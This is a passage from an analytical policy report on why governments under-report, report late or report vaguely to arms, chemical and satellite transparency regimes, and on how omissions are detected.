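Lack of capacity is also a poor explanation for the register's decline. The 2016 expert group identified 69 states that had voted for the register in the General Assembly in 2011 or 2013 but filed nothing from 2011 to 2015. Of these, 61 had filed in earlier years, so they had known how to do it, and a nil report takes little work. More likely, the official who used to file moved on, or nobody reminded the successor.

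The timing of the UN's outreach fits this. The UN held ten regional workshops to promote the register between 2001 and 2009, half of them in Africa. The group's account seems to place all but one of the ten by 2006. Seventeen African states filed in 2001 and again in 2003, the region's highest totals. The average fell to one a year in 2012–2015, and no African state filed in 2015. High participation did not last long after the workshops, though other things also changed over those years, so the workshops may not have caused it.

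### Overlap, secrecy and indifference

Officials often complain of reporting fatigue. For small arms alone, UNIDIR's *Small Arms Light Weapons Flows and Transfer Controls* (2026) lists the treaty, a UN protocol on firearms, a UN Programme of Action and several regional agreements that require or request data. But duplication can't have started the register's decline, because filings began to fall after 2008 and the first treaty reports were not due until 2016. Register filings have risen since 2016.

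The states with the most overlapping reporting duties are among the most likely to report. Members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have a political commitment to exchange their register filings, and many also report to the European Union. Even in 2012, the register's worst year, 16 of the 23 states in the UN's Eastern European group filed. Once a government has gathered the data for one report, the next takes little extra work, but each additional form may well give a government that has gathered nothing another reason to put off reporting altogether.

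Security worries seem to affect what governments disclose more than whether they file. Of the 50 treaty members that published a 2024 report, 15 indicated leaving out sensitive information. Poland filed but left out its donations to Ukraine. Secrecy is a more convincing explanation for not filing in the Middle East, where only Lebanon and Qatar filed with the register between 2012 and 2015.

A related complaint is that the register is unfair to importers. States are asked to report the weapons they buy abroad but only invited to report those they buy from their own factories, so a country that imports all its tanks is expected to disclose its purchases while one that builds its own is not. In 2022, only four of the filings that UNIDIR examined included domestic purchases. This unfairness could explain the fall in import reports, but so could weak capacity, since many importers have small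 administrations.

Governments may also see little point in filing. Schiaffino told the 2024–2025 expert group that it was crucial "above all" for countries to make more productive use of the register. Governments can often learn about a neighbour's new missiles from the press or SIPRI, and UNIDIR noted that anyone can now look up arms deliveries on a phone. The register has also been less relevant to many African and Latin American states, which worry more about smuggled rifles than battle tanks, because small arms have never been one of its seven main categories.

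In 2024, 100 states reported to the UN on how they were carrying out the Programme of Action on small arms, which, like the register, is not legally binding. Only 65 filed with the register. Many governments will evidently fill in a long UN questionnaire when the subject concerns them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since small-arms reports are due only every two years and the 2024 reports preceded a major conference, where a missing report might have been embarrassing. Still, more states might report to a register if reports were due less often and timed to an event, rather than due every spring.

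Governments face no penalty for failing to report under either arms scheme, so an official who is short of data, time or interest can skip the report. This explains why small obstacles are enough to prevent reporting, but not why Sierra Leone files and Guinea doesn't, because the lack of a penalty applies to both. Governments can also support the register in principle without reporting to it. No state has ever voted against a General Assembly resolution on the register, but of the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 filed nothing in that year or the next four.

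### Three attempts to make filing easier

Under the expert group's 2016 proposal, a state can file a rolling nil report, which declares that it has no transfers to report. UNODA then counts the state as participating for up to three years and asks it each year whether anything has changed. This addresses the largest part of the decline, and participation has since risen from 54 states in 2015 to between 65 and 76 in recent years.

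Part of any such rise would come from the counting method, because one form can add a participant in three successive years. A rolling nil report is also less informative than a yearly one. It records what a government intended at the start, so if the government buys helicopters in the second year and ignores UNODA's letter, the register will show a false nil. A rolling report is probably still better than no report. But the form itself can't have been the main obstacle, because an expert group recommended a simplified nil form in 2000 and nil reports still collapsed later that decade.

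The idea would help less with the treaty, because its reports must include small arms and nearly every country imports some pistols or rifles for its police. Stohl and Bramlett found that only four of the 46 public reports for 2024 that used a version of the treaty's template were nil for both imports and exports. Those four came from Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone.

Since 2021, the Arms Trade Treaty's reporting template has asked whether UNODA may also use the report for the UN register. Members agreed to this for 39% of the reports on 2021 transfers and 59% of those on 2025 transfers (41 of 70). This surely saves some officials work, but it is less clear whether it has brought new states into the register. Without those 41 reports, only about 31 states would have filed in 2026, far fewer than in the worst year on record, so many of the 41 would probably have filed anyway.

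Forwarding more treaty reports to UNODA would also add few reports to the public register, because governments that keep their treaty reports confidential are unlikely to want them there. Excluding those confidential reports, UNODA could realistically have received about 49 reports on 2025 transfers, and it received 41. Forwarding also can't add reports from states that file with neither body, or from the more than 70 UN members outside the treaty.

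Few members have used the treaty's online reporting tool. They used it for 18% of the reports on 2018 transfers and for about 8%, or six reports, in the latest rounds. Members that answered the secretariat's survey mostly attributed this to a lack of awareness or training and to a preference for Word or PDF documents that they could edit offline. Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, stresses the lack of awareness and notes that most respondents wanted to upgrade the tool rather than replace it. They asked for fields prefilled from the previous year, clearer error messages and spreadsheet uploads.

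These changes would be welcome, but they speed up only submission, the last and easiest step. Most of the work is passing a draft around several ministries beforehand, and an offline document suits that. The UN register's experience is not encouraging, since participation fell to its lowest point in 2012, the year UNODA launched an online tool for it. The tool came out in May, initially in English only.

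Helping states gather the data addresses the cause of non-reporting more directly. A SIPRI project with Cameroon produced a manual, publicly available in English and French, that sets out a national reporting procedure. The advice was to decide early which offices hold which records, and to write the process down so that new staff can follow it. Between March and August 2026, three small island states, the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles, sent in 11 overdue treaty reports, so a long failure to report need not be permanent.

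Such help reaches few of the states that need it. The treaty's secretariat is using European Union money to prepare tailored support for five requests, some of which may not be about reporting, while 45 members have yet to file reports for 2025. In March 2026, the chair of the working group invited delegations to propose new ways of getting members to report, but no delegation proposed any.

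## Why filings arrive late

Nearly a quarter of the governments that declare chemical activities miss the annual deadline, about half of them by more than a month. Roughly twice as many missed it 15 years ago, and it isn't clear why the number fell. Most of the delay probably occurs while officials collect data from companies and other ministries. Satellite filings can take much longer because the Registration Convention sets no deadline for them, and the UN may need several more months to publish them.

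### The chemical record

The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts the states that missed the 90-day deadline for declaring the past year's activities, in each round since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The count excludes nil declarations, which are voluntary.

| Activities in | States that filed late, year by year | Yearly average |
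|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 20, 20, 32, 31, 36 | 28 |
| 2002–2006 | 30, 48, 42, 26, 34 | 36 |
| 2007–2012 | 47, 34, 44, 38, 38, 39 | 40 |
| 2013–2018 | 22, 17, 14, 16, 16, 8 | 16 |
| 2019–2023 | 28, 22, 15, 17, 20 | 20 |

The early rise came partly from the Convention's growing membership, which increased the number of states that could file late. The lasting fall came between the declarations for 2012 and those for 2013. Declarations for 2019 were due in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and 28 states filed late, 13 of them by more than two months. Filing improved the next year, and the OPCW's 2021 *Status Report* suggests that a major reason may have been that governments had adapted to the pandemic.

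For 2017, 75 states filed on time. For 2024, 69 of the 90 states with declarable activities did (77%), and for 2025 only 66 states did. The pandemic is a poor explanation for the late filings for 2024 and 2025.

Filing dates published by the OPCW show that 21 declarations for 2024 were late, by a median of 35 days. Belgium, Iraq and Latvia filed one day late, and four more states were no more than eight days late. Indonesia was four months late and Turkmenistan almost eight months.

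Of the 69 states that met the deadline, 34 finished in the last five days. Governments evidently work towards the date, so a sick official or a slow ministry can make a declaration late. This may be why the late states are not the same every year. At least seven of the 21 late states had been on time the year before, and seven were on time the year after.

### How counting rules change the rate

The OPCW counts a whole declaration as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline. Denmark's declaration for 2020 counted as on time because Denmark sent most of it on 31 March 2021, even though the part on its facility for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous category, came six weeks later.

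The rule for counting partly late declarations makes a modest difference overall. For 2017, the OPCW's 2019 *Status Report* counted 75 of 90 states (83%) as on time. But 18 states had sent at least part of their declaration late, and counting all of them as late would have left 72 states (80%) on time. An early filing can also be incomplete. Uzbekistan's declaration for 2024 arrived on 5 December, before the year was over.

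The on-time rate also depends on when it is calculated, because the OPCW divides by the number of declarations it has received so far. By 31 May 2025, 83 states had declared activities for 2024, according to the OPCW's June 2025 *Status Report*, and 69 of them (83%) had filed on time. Seven more states filed over the next ten months, which lowered the rate to 77%. The OPCW doesn't count missing declarations because it can't be sure which states owe one. In May 2025, for example, it was asking eight states that had declared activities for 2023, but not yet for 2024, whether they still had any.

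Late reports have the opposite effect on the Arms Trade Treaty's rates. The treaty's secretariat knows how many members owe a report and divides by that number, so the rates keep rising for years as late reports arrive. Recent rounds therefore look too good in the chemical figures and too bad in the arms figures. Readers can't learn much from either rate about the states that never file.

### What the OPCW tried

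In November 2007, the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member governments, adopted a decision on late declarations. The Council asked states to meet the deadlines and to warn the secretariat as early as possible if they expected difficulties. It also told the secretariat to publicise the requirements at regional meetings and elsewhere.

47 states were late with their declarations for 2007, the first after the decision, which was one short of the record. The OPCW describes a "significant improvement" that began with the next round and was maintained. If more states were filing, the share of declarations arriving on time may well have risen. But 44 states were late for 2009, the third-highest number in the series, and the count stayed near 40 until the declarations for 2012. If the appeal had worked by itself, it should have had an effect sooner.

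The secretariat has credited the later fall to its joint efforts with governments. Those efforts took several forms, and the evidence for each is thin:

- **Reminders.** The secretariat writes to every member before the deadline. It did so in years with few late declarations and in years with many, so the letters can't explain the difference between those years. They may still prevent some lateness.
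- **Training and meetings.** The secretariat raised the decision at eight events in 2018 and nine in 2024. Eight states were late in the round after the first set of events, and 21 in the round after the second.
- **Electronic filing.** Governments can send declarations through the OPCW's Secure Information Exchange, an encrypted online system. It carried 44 states' declarations for 2017 and 43 states' declarations for 2024, while the number of late states rose from 16 to 21. Faster transmission saves little time if officials are still waiting for the data.
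- **Individual contact.** The secretariat met representatives of states that had filed late. Of the 16 that were late for 2016, eight were on time for 2017.

Individual contact has the best evidence, but some of the eight states that improved after meetings with the secretariat would probably have improved anyway. Seven of the 21 states that were late for 2024 were on time the next year, when the secretariat said it was ready to hold such meetings. That is a third, compared with half after the earlier meetings, but with so few states, the difference could easily be chance. The meetings also did nothing for states that had not yet been late. At least seven of the 15 states in the secretariat's first count of late filers for 2017 had not been among the 16 late filers of the year before.

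These measures may have worked together, or after a delay. Since 2008, the secretariat has also reported to the Executive Council on which states filed and when, twice a year for most of that period, and embarrassment could plausibly build up over several reports. But the number of late states fell from 39 to 22 in a single year, which looks more like the result of a specific change in the secretariat's practice or its counting. The OPCW doesn't specify in its notes to the series whether it always counted partly late declarations as on time.

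Few governments explain why they file late. Of the 18 states that sent at least part of their 2017 declaration late, 13 told the secretariat nothing. Three cited logistical difficulties, and one had trouble preparing the declaration. Another had trouble with logistics, identifying declarable activities and collecting the data. Warnings are still rare. Only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore sent one before the latest deadline.

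### Why forecasts are more punctual

Governments must also forecast the coming year's activities at plants that handle scheduled chemicals, and they usually file these forecasts on time. Of 41 states, 39 (95%) sent at least part of their forecast for 2025 by the deadline.

Some filings arrive later than others mainly because different states file them. Only countries with certain kinds of plant must file a forecast, and these countries tend to have large chemical industries and experienced officials. Most of the others declare only plants that make unscheduled chemicals, or national totals for trade in scheduled ones.

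The states that file forecasts are also more punctual with their other declarations. According to the OPCW's lists, 40 states forecast activities for 2026. Of these, 36 (90%) had declared their 2024 activities by the deadline, compared with 33 (66%) of the other 50 states that declared activities for that year. So most of the gap between the 95% on-time rate for forecasts and the 77% rate for past activities reflects which states file forecasts.

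Forecasts are also easier to prepare, because they involve far fewer companies. The UK's figures show how large the difference can be.

### Collecting data from companies

The British national authority, an office in the energy ministry, contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The Act requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to provide the information the government asks for, which they enter in a secure online database. The authority then compiles the national declaration and sends it through the OPCW's electronic system.

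| What the organisations reported in 2025 | UK organisations | Forecast also required? |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals | 1 | Yes |
| Schedule 2 chemicals above the thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals above the thresholds | 0 | Yes |
| Large-scale production of unscheduled organic chemicals | 66 | No |
| Smaller amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, for national totals | 253 | No |

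The forecasts depend on about ten organisations, while the declaration on past activities depends on more than 250, most of them small users and traders whose figures the authority adds together. The UK applies no minimum quantity to Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so even tiny amounts count. A national total isn't complete until every company has answered, so one slow trader can delay it.

The UK's filing dates fit this explanation. The UK sent its forecasts for 2026 about six weeks early, but it filed its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, only 13 days before the deadline. The authority had almost 30 years of practice, a legal power to demand data and a database built for the purpose. A government that has to find its traders before asking them for spreadsheets could easily need more than 90 days.

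Many small reporters also remain after the large plants disappear. The number of British organisations declaring unscheduled chemicals has fallen from 132 in 1997 to 66, but the number contributing to the national totals has barely changed in the past decade. The authority's workload has therefore fallen much less than the number of chemical production sites in the country.

### Satellites without a deadline

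Satellite operators often have a deadline for giving their data to their governments. UNOOSA found that some countries set it at 14 days after launch. But the Registration Convention only requires governments to file "as soon as practicable", which can mean years.

Without a common filing date, each office's routine determines when its filings go out. Some governments told UNOOSA that they send each registration separately, while others collect them and file monthly, quarterly, twice a year or annually. If a country files once a year, the registration of a satellite launched in January can wait almost 12 months, even if everyone does their job promptly. Batches save officials work, and countries with many launches could hardly manage without them, but readers wait far less for a monthly batch than for an annual one.

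Some officials also delay filing until the US Space Force assigns the satellite an international designator, although the Convention also accepts a national registration number. Others wait until a small satellite has left the International Space Station, which may be long after the rocket carrying it launched.

A fixed deadline would give officials a date to work towards and let outsiders identify late filers, though the chemical record shows that it would not guarantee prompt filing. The rush of chemical declarations in the last days of March is good evidence that governments respond to a deadline, even when missing it has little consequence for them.

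### Registration before launch

Most of the information in a satellite's registry entry is available before launch. Officials already know the satellite's name, owner, function and planned orbit, and should know which state will register it. A United Nations document describes an informal arrangement under which the French space agency has notified the US military of upcoming launches a few days ahead, giving the date, payloads and target orbits.

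One government that registers satellites when it authorises their launch told UNOOSA that this had significantly shortened its delay in filing with the UN, to about two weeks.

However, the two weeks begin only when the operator's data on the actual orbit arrive. If the operator took three months to send them, the UN would receive the filing about three and a half months after launch. UNOOSA's study also doesn't give the government's earlier delay, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The method is still promising because it moves the slow work to before launch. Adding a 14-day limit for the operator's update would bring the total delay to about a month.

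If satellites are registered early, officials will have to correct or delete some entries in the national registry, because some launches fail and some satellites end up in the wrong orbit. That seems a minor drawback, since the government doesn't file with the UN until it has the actual orbit.

### Delay at the UN

A filing can also wait after it reaches the UN. In September 2025, the United States registered its launches from May and June of that year, more than 500 satellites, most of them for SpaceX's Starlink network. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) reproduces the filing, which has the document number ST/SG/SER.E/1302. Its progress was as follows:

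| Date | Event | Days since the first launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | First launch in the batch | 0 |
| 28 June 2025 | Last launch in the batch | 57 |
| 29 September 2025 | Date of the US diplomatic note to the UN | 150 |
| 3 October 2025 | UNOOSA enters the satellites in the register | 154 |
| 23 December 2025 | Date on the UN document | 235 |
| 23 February 2026 | UNOOSA still lists the filing as "being processed" | 297 |

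The United States filed three months after the last launch its filing covered. Because the filing combined two months of launches, the delay for the earliest satellites was up to eight weeks longer. The filing also included three satellites launched almost three years earlier, in November 2022, which the US said it had identified only after its previous report. Objects that had fallen out of orbit on 1 June were reported to the UN four months late.

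UNOOSA then took only four days to put the data in the register. But the UN publishes every filing in all its official languages, and almost five months after the US note, it hadn't finished publishing this one. Anyone who relied on the published documents could have waited about as long for the UN as for the US government. The online index, which might have given them the information sooner, was still offline.

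This was one of the 24 filings on UNOOSA's processing list that day. UNOOSA doesn't seem to process filings strictly in order. It numbers its documents roughly in sequence and had reached 1310, but documents 1228, from Italy, and 1237, from China, were still on the list. Both also appear on an earlier list, along with filings from Indonesia, Portugal, Spain and the United States that had left the queue by February.

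Some of this waiting may be for governments to answer UNOOSA's questions about errors or conflicting registrations. But even a long filing should not take months if it has no such problems. The US document is 34 pages long, nearly all tables of names, dates and orbits, which need little translation. UNOOSA could publish such tables as soon as it enters them in the register, much as the UN's arms register does, and add the other languages later.

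UNOOSA has been developing an online portal for registrations, and governments have begun to send it spreadsheets for large groups of satellites. Both should reduce retyping. Some officials would also let operators enter their own data, so that the government only has to approve it. That would shorten the national stage, where the US filing spent its first 150 days, but readers would see filings sooner only if UNOOSA also stopped delaying publication for translation.

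## Entries that say too little to be useful

Many filings satisfy the rules but contain little useful information. In its filing for March 2025, the United States gave 172 of 173 space objects the same function code, which it uses for internet satellites, military satellites and a space telescope. Governments keep about three in ten Arms Trade Treaty reports from the public, and many of the public ones don't show which country received which weapons. Chemical declarations are much more detailed, but outsiders can't read them. Secrecy explains some of these gaps, but loose wording and the lack of anyone to send back poor entries probably explain more.

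### What a satellite is for

The Registration Convention requires states to report a satellite's "general function" but doesn't define the phrase. The United States reports it as one of five letter codes. A United Nations document from August 2025 reproduces the US filing for March and April of that year and includes a key to the codes. Code A is for testing spaceflight technology, B for research in the upper atmosphere or outer space, D for spent rocket parts and E for reusable spacecraft. Code C covers "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications".

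Every object launched in March got a C except a reusable Dragon capsule. The C entries include more than 100 Starlink satellites and 12 satellites with "USA" numbers, which the US gives its military and intelligence satellites. They also include SPHEREx, a NASA telescope that maps the sky in infrared, and the four PUNCH satellites, which NASA uses to study the Sun's outer atmosphere. Code B would have fitted the NASA missions much better. Their purpose is public, so the most likely explanation is that someone enters C by default and nobody objects.

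Jakhu and colleagues collected other governments' descriptions of satellites with military uses:

| Satellite | Purpose | Function in the register |
|---|---|---|
| US satellite launched in August 2013 | Photographic reconnaissance | "practical applications and uses of space technology such as weather or communications" |
| Russia's Meridian, 2010 | Military communications | "intended for assignments on behalf of the Ministry of Defence" |
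| China's Yaogan 19, 2013 | Military reconnaissance | "remote sensing" |
| France's Elisa satellites | Electronic intelligence | "microsatellite d'écoute" (listening microsatellite) |

The Russian wording is better than the Soviet Union's "investigation of the upper atmosphere and outer space", because readers now learn at least that the satellite is military. UNOOSA says some governments still regard such satellites as "deniable", but its examples of wording in use include "military communication", so at least one government is willing to be specific.

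A registry entry that is vague about a satellite's function can still help a state find out whose satellite hit its own, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a neighbour's new satellite is watching its army.

### Where a satellite is

Governments do much better at reporting orbits, for which the Convention lists four specific figures. Jakhu and colleagues found orbital data for 6,041 of 6,586 registered satellites (92%), and most of the figures agreed very well with US tracking data. The same officials usually report both the orbit and the purpose, so the contrast is good evidence that precise wording gets more precise answers, though not conclusive, because an orbit is also harder to hide than a purpose.

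Many of the 545 gaps are harmless. In 156 cases, the spacecraft had gone into deep space or was escaping Earth's gravity. Another 81 involved geostationary satellites from countries other than the US and Russia. Geostationary satellites all have nearly the same orbit, so governments often give only a longitude. That leaves 308 satellites: 237 American, 45 Russian or Soviet, and 26 from elsewhere. Some of the American ones had already fallen back to Earth by the time the US reported them.

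A few entries give an orbit that is useless for finding the satellite. The Convention doesn't specify what date the figures should apply to. For USA 197, a classified satellite, the United States registered an orbit between 918 and 36,319 kilometres high. The satellite was briefly in that orbit while still attached to its rocket, which released it into a quite different orbit a few hours later. Jakhu and colleagues describe this as standard practice for classified US payloads and found no other country that does it.

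Other errors look careless. For several US military satellites, officials seem to have entered nautical miles as kilometres, which understates the altitude by almost half. In at least one case they apparently forgot to subtract the Earth's radius, which adds more than 6,000 kilometres to the altitude.

### Satellites that are no longer there

Entries also go out of date. The Convention requires governments to report re-entries where feasible, but fewer than a third of the treaty parties that UNOOSA consulted in 2023 said they do or will. Not all of the others are neglecting the duty, since some had not yet had a satellite re-enter and some were still setting up a procedure.

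This figure also counts governments rather than satellites. The United States, which owns most recent satellites, listed nearly 90 objects that had left orbit in March 2025, each with its date. But the register is still awkward to use if many small countries' entries are out of date, because readers can't tell whether a satellite with no re-entry date is still in orbit.

Even a re-entry notice may leave out the most important fact. The register does not show that China and the US each destroyed one of their own satellites with a weapon. China destroyed a weather satellite in a test in January 2007, and Jakhu and colleagues found that it had registered the satellite but never reported its loss or the debris. The US shot down a satellite in February 2008 and reported the loss and some of the debris, but not the cause.

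### What forms and guidance have changed

The General Assembly's 2007 recommendations encouraged governments to provide more than the Convention requires, and UNOOSA turned the recommendations into a model form. Part A covers the required items and Part B the recommended extras. Part C is for changes of supervision, such as when an operator sells a satellite in orbit, and Part D is for anything else a government wants to add.

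More than two-thirds of the participants in UNOOSA's study that had registered satellites use UNOOSA's registration form, and others based their national forms on it. Nearly two-thirds named the satellite's owner or operator in their latest filing, which the Convention doesn't require. Fewer than half give the position of their geostationary satellites. UNOOSA has no comparable figures from before 2007, so it is unclear how much more information the form brought in, but asking for information in a labelled box plausibly gets more answers than requesting it in a paragraph of a resolution.

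The form has had less effect on the register as a whole, because the US files its own table, which has no column for owner or operator. A form can therefore be popular with governments and still not be used for most new entries. The form also doesn't solve the problem of vague functions, since Part A repeats the Convention's requirement. A list of specific functions to choose from might help, but it would achieve little if one category fit almost everything, as in the US codes.

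UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a practical guide presented on 11 September 2025, encourages governments to use the model form, volunteer extra information and report re-entries. The next US filing, sent 18 days later, again used code C for almost everything. That filing came too soon to judge the toolkit by, but the toolkit is voluntary, like the 2007 recommendations, which the US has had many years to act on.

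### Arms reports without buyers or models

Members of the Arms Trade Treaty have agreed that a report should contain at least the number or value of the weapons and the country that finally received or supplied them. Stohl and Bramlett read the 50 public reports on 2024 transfers and found many entries that do not meet this minimum. Norway reported that several of its exports of major weapons had gone to "multiple states". Botswana gave "various" as the source of all its imports. Iceland reported only how many items it had traded, as it has every year.

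Other governments list their customers but give one total for all of them. Suppose a country reports exporting 10,000 rifles to four states, one of which is at war. The state at war could have received 50 rifles or 9,000, and nobody can check the total against the importers' reports unless all four have filed. Costa and Holtom (2026) found in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* that seven members always combine small-arms figures in their public reports. Another 17 have done so at least once after giving separate figures.

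Entries that leave out the model also hide how capable a weapon is. A 40-year-old tank and a new one each count as one battle tank, although the new one may be far more capable. In 2025, a UN expert group recommended that governments name the model or type in their filings with the UN arms register. The treaty's guidance sets no such minimum, yet 49 members have named the model or type of small arms they reported. Of the 22 states that publicly reported exports of major weapons in 2024, 19 described the items in at least one category. Most governments evidently don't consider model names too sensitive to publish.

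Readers also need to know whether a figure covers licences, which show what a government was willing to sell, or deliveries, which show where the weapons are. For exports of major weapons, 12 of the 22 states reported deliveries, four reported licences, three reported a mixture and three didn't specify. The United Kingdom said its figures included both but didn't mark which were which. Germany, which reported licences for its small arms, warned that a licence sets a maximum and can last more than a year, so adding up several years of licences could greatly overstate what it shipped.

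According to Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), only 23% of members had filed a report on 2024 transfers that was detailed enough to be "meaningfully transparent". These reports made up a third of all those filed and about half of those that the public can read.

### Gaps that protect a secret and gaps that don't

Military secrecy clearly causes some of the omissions. At least five governments left out details of their arms exports to Ukraine in 2024. The Netherlands, for example, withheld the number of F-16 fighters it had sent, and Belgium withheld the number of Sidewinder missiles. These numbers would have been useful to Russia. Both governments marked the omission, so readers at least know that something is missing.

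Commercial secrecy is harder to identify, because the treaty's template has a single box for withholding "commercially sensitive or national security information". Separate boxes would show which reason a government had.

Many other gaps don't protect any useful secret. Some reports don't state whether a figure refers to licences or deliveries. In Japan's report, officials ticked a box to indicate that they had not used national weapon definitions, but then attached tables organised by customs codes. Anyone with a checklist could find such errors in minutes and ask the government to correct them.

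Governments also publish facts at home that they leave out of their treaty reports. Costa and Holtom note that Romania publishes the origin, destination and type of weapons it allows through its territory, and that the Netherlands publishes the arms exports it refuses, with its reasons. The treaty doesn't require members to report any of this, but both governments are willing to disclose it at home, where their parliaments ask for it.

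Sweden left the number of missiles out of its UN arms filings for decades and publicly explained why only when the treaty's working group provided an occasion. The satellite register has the same weakness. When North Korea registered a satellite in 2013 "for surveying crops, forest resources and natural disasters", the UN apparently recorded this without inquiry. Jakhu and colleagues conclude that the Convention gives the UN no authority to question what governments submit.

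### Reports that only governments can read

According to Nijs, the share of Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) reports that only treaty members can read rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020, and has since fallen slightly. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting records that the secretariat put the share at 31% of submitted reports in March 2026. Wilton Park's *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026) argues that the trend makes it harder to understand how states behave in the arms trade.

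The best defence of restricted reports is that some governments would otherwise file nothing. Eleven of the 22 states that restricted their 2024 reports, including China, Brazil and Nigeria, had never published a report, so some of them may have filed only because they could restrict access. The other 11 had published at least one before, so in their case restriction probably kept information from the public without adding a filing. Paraguay, for example, published four of its early reports but restricted all five it filed in 2025.

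### Whether confidentiality buys detail

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant that handles more than a threshold amount of a Schedule 2 chemical must disclose its owner and address, the chemical, and the amounts it made, processed or consumed. For the less dangerous Schedule 3 chemicals, it only has to give a production range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes. In return, the OPCW, which implements the treaty, must protect whatever a government designates as confidential. Few companies would willingly disclose such figures if their competitors could read them.

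Because this detail is confidential, the public can't check it. A journalist can't find out from the OPCW's published lists whether a particular factory has been declared, and researchers can't compare declared production with trade statistics, as they do for arms, so they have to trust the inspectors. Governments can still publish some information without breaking confidentiality, as Britain does with its counts of reporting organisations.

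Confidentiality alone may not explain why the chemical declarations are detailed, because the Convention also prescribes their contents and inspectors compare them with the plants. Restricted arms reports are confidential but have neither prescribed contents nor inspections. They are also unsuitable for real military secrets, since more than 100 governments can read them. Restricting a report mainly hides it from researchers, journalists and states outside the treaty, and researchers are the readers most likely to complain when a recipient is missing.

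Finland comes closest to a test of whether countries disclose more in private. It reported its small-arms imports publicly for 2015 to 2021, restricted its whole report for 2022, and restricted only the import section for 2023. Its report for 2024 was fully public again and, for the first time, listed no small-arms imports. Stohl and Bramlett noticed the change but could not see the restricted material. Finland may have disclosed more in private, or it may have stopped reporting these imports in 2022.

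The treaty's secretariat holds both restricted and public reports, so it could settle whether they differ in detail. It could publish the percentage of each kind that gives the recipient, the quantity and the model, without revealing any individual transfer.

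## How missing and false declarations are found

A careful reader can spot a vague entry in a register, but finding a missing or false one takes outside evidence. For satellites that evidence is very good, because other people can track objects in orbit. For arms, an importer's report can reveal a deal that the exporter left out, unless the importer also left it out or filed no report. Chemical weapons inspectors can compare a declaration with the plant it describes, but their routine visits cover only declared sites. Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration for a decade, but they found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets only after the government fell.

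### Tracking satellites

Counting unregistered satellites requires a list of launches that doesn't depend on governments' filings. McDowell therefore keeps what governments filed separate from what he learned elsewhere. If he had filled the register's gaps with tracking data, the two lists would match and he couldn't tell which satellites governments had failed to register.

The method also works for satellites older than the register. For example, the Soviet Union later registered the payloads it had launched before 1962, but the United States did not.

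Checking declarations against tracking data is weakest for the United States, because the US military produces much of that data. The US catalogue lists two manoeuvring US spacecraft as debris, so a check that relied on it alone could have missed them.

Tracking also reveals little about a satellite's purpose or who is legally responsible for it. The two New Skies satellites stayed off the register for more than 15 years even though their orbits were known.

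Large industrial plants are almost as visible as satellites. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) names four plants that Burma had not declared, three making urea fertiliser and one making methanol. It concludes that their capacity was "probably" large enough to require a declaration. Whether a plant must be declared is hard to confirm from a distance, because the duty depends on how much it produced in a year, not on its capacity.

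American officials also believe that Burma ran a sulphur mustard programme near Tonbo in the 1980s. Burma's first declaration, in September 2015, listed no chemical weapons or weapons plants. Five years later, the Americans showed Burmese officials photographs of the laboratory, the production equipment and the programme's leaders. The civilian government had promised to meet its obligations, but the military never admitted to the programme, and the talks stopped after the coup of February 2021. Outsiders can't check all the intelligence behind these claims, and the evidence has not led to a corrected declaration.

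### Comparing both sides of a deal

Outsiders can't track a crate of rifles from the ground, but the exporter and importer should both know about each transfer. Suppose exporters report 60 deliveries in a year, importers report 50, and an analyst who matches the reports finds 40 deliveries on both lists. The number of known deliveries is then 60 + 50 − 40 = 70.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many deliveries neither side reported. Importers reported 40 of the exporters' 60 deliveries, or two-thirds. If importers report two-thirds of all deliveries, then their 50 reports are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 75:

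estimated total = (exporters' reports × importers' reports) / matches = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

About five deliveries are probably on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

The formula assumes that the two sides' omissions are unrelated and that the analyst recognises every match. Neither assumption is safe for arms, as some variations on the example show:

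| Situation | True total | Known deliveries | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are unrelated | 75 | 70 | 75 |
| Both sides also hide 20 more deliveries | 95 | 70 | 75 |
| The analyst fails to recognise 10 of the 40 matches | 75 | 80, counting 10 twice | 100 |
| 40 deliveries are open and 40 are discreet | 80 | 60 | 64 |

When both sides hide the same 20 deliveries, none of the three numbers in the formula changes, so the estimate stays at 75 and is too low. The last row shows that the estimate can be too low even if nobody coordinates. Each side independently reports 90% of the open deliveries but only 30% of the discreet ones. Each reports 48, of which 36 match, and the formula gives 64 instead of 80. This problem is realistic because a sale that embarrasses the exporter will often embarrass the importer too.

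Unrecognised matches push the estimate the other way, and they have many innocent causes. An exporter may report a licence when the importer reports a delivery, or a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January. The 2024 reports that Stohl and Bramlett examined contain several others:

- Poland left out its imports of certain major weapons, so a supplier's accurate report of those sales has no counterpart.
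- Australia and Denmark left the number of items blank for some exports to Ukraine.
- New Zealand reported trade in shotguns under a national category that its partners may not use.
- Switzerland indicated that it had used its own weapon definitions but didn't supply them.
- South Africa apparently reported its imports on the form's export pages, after changing the headings. A computer program that matched reports by page could easily take purchases for sales.

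A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask both governments a question, and weak evidence that either has lied.

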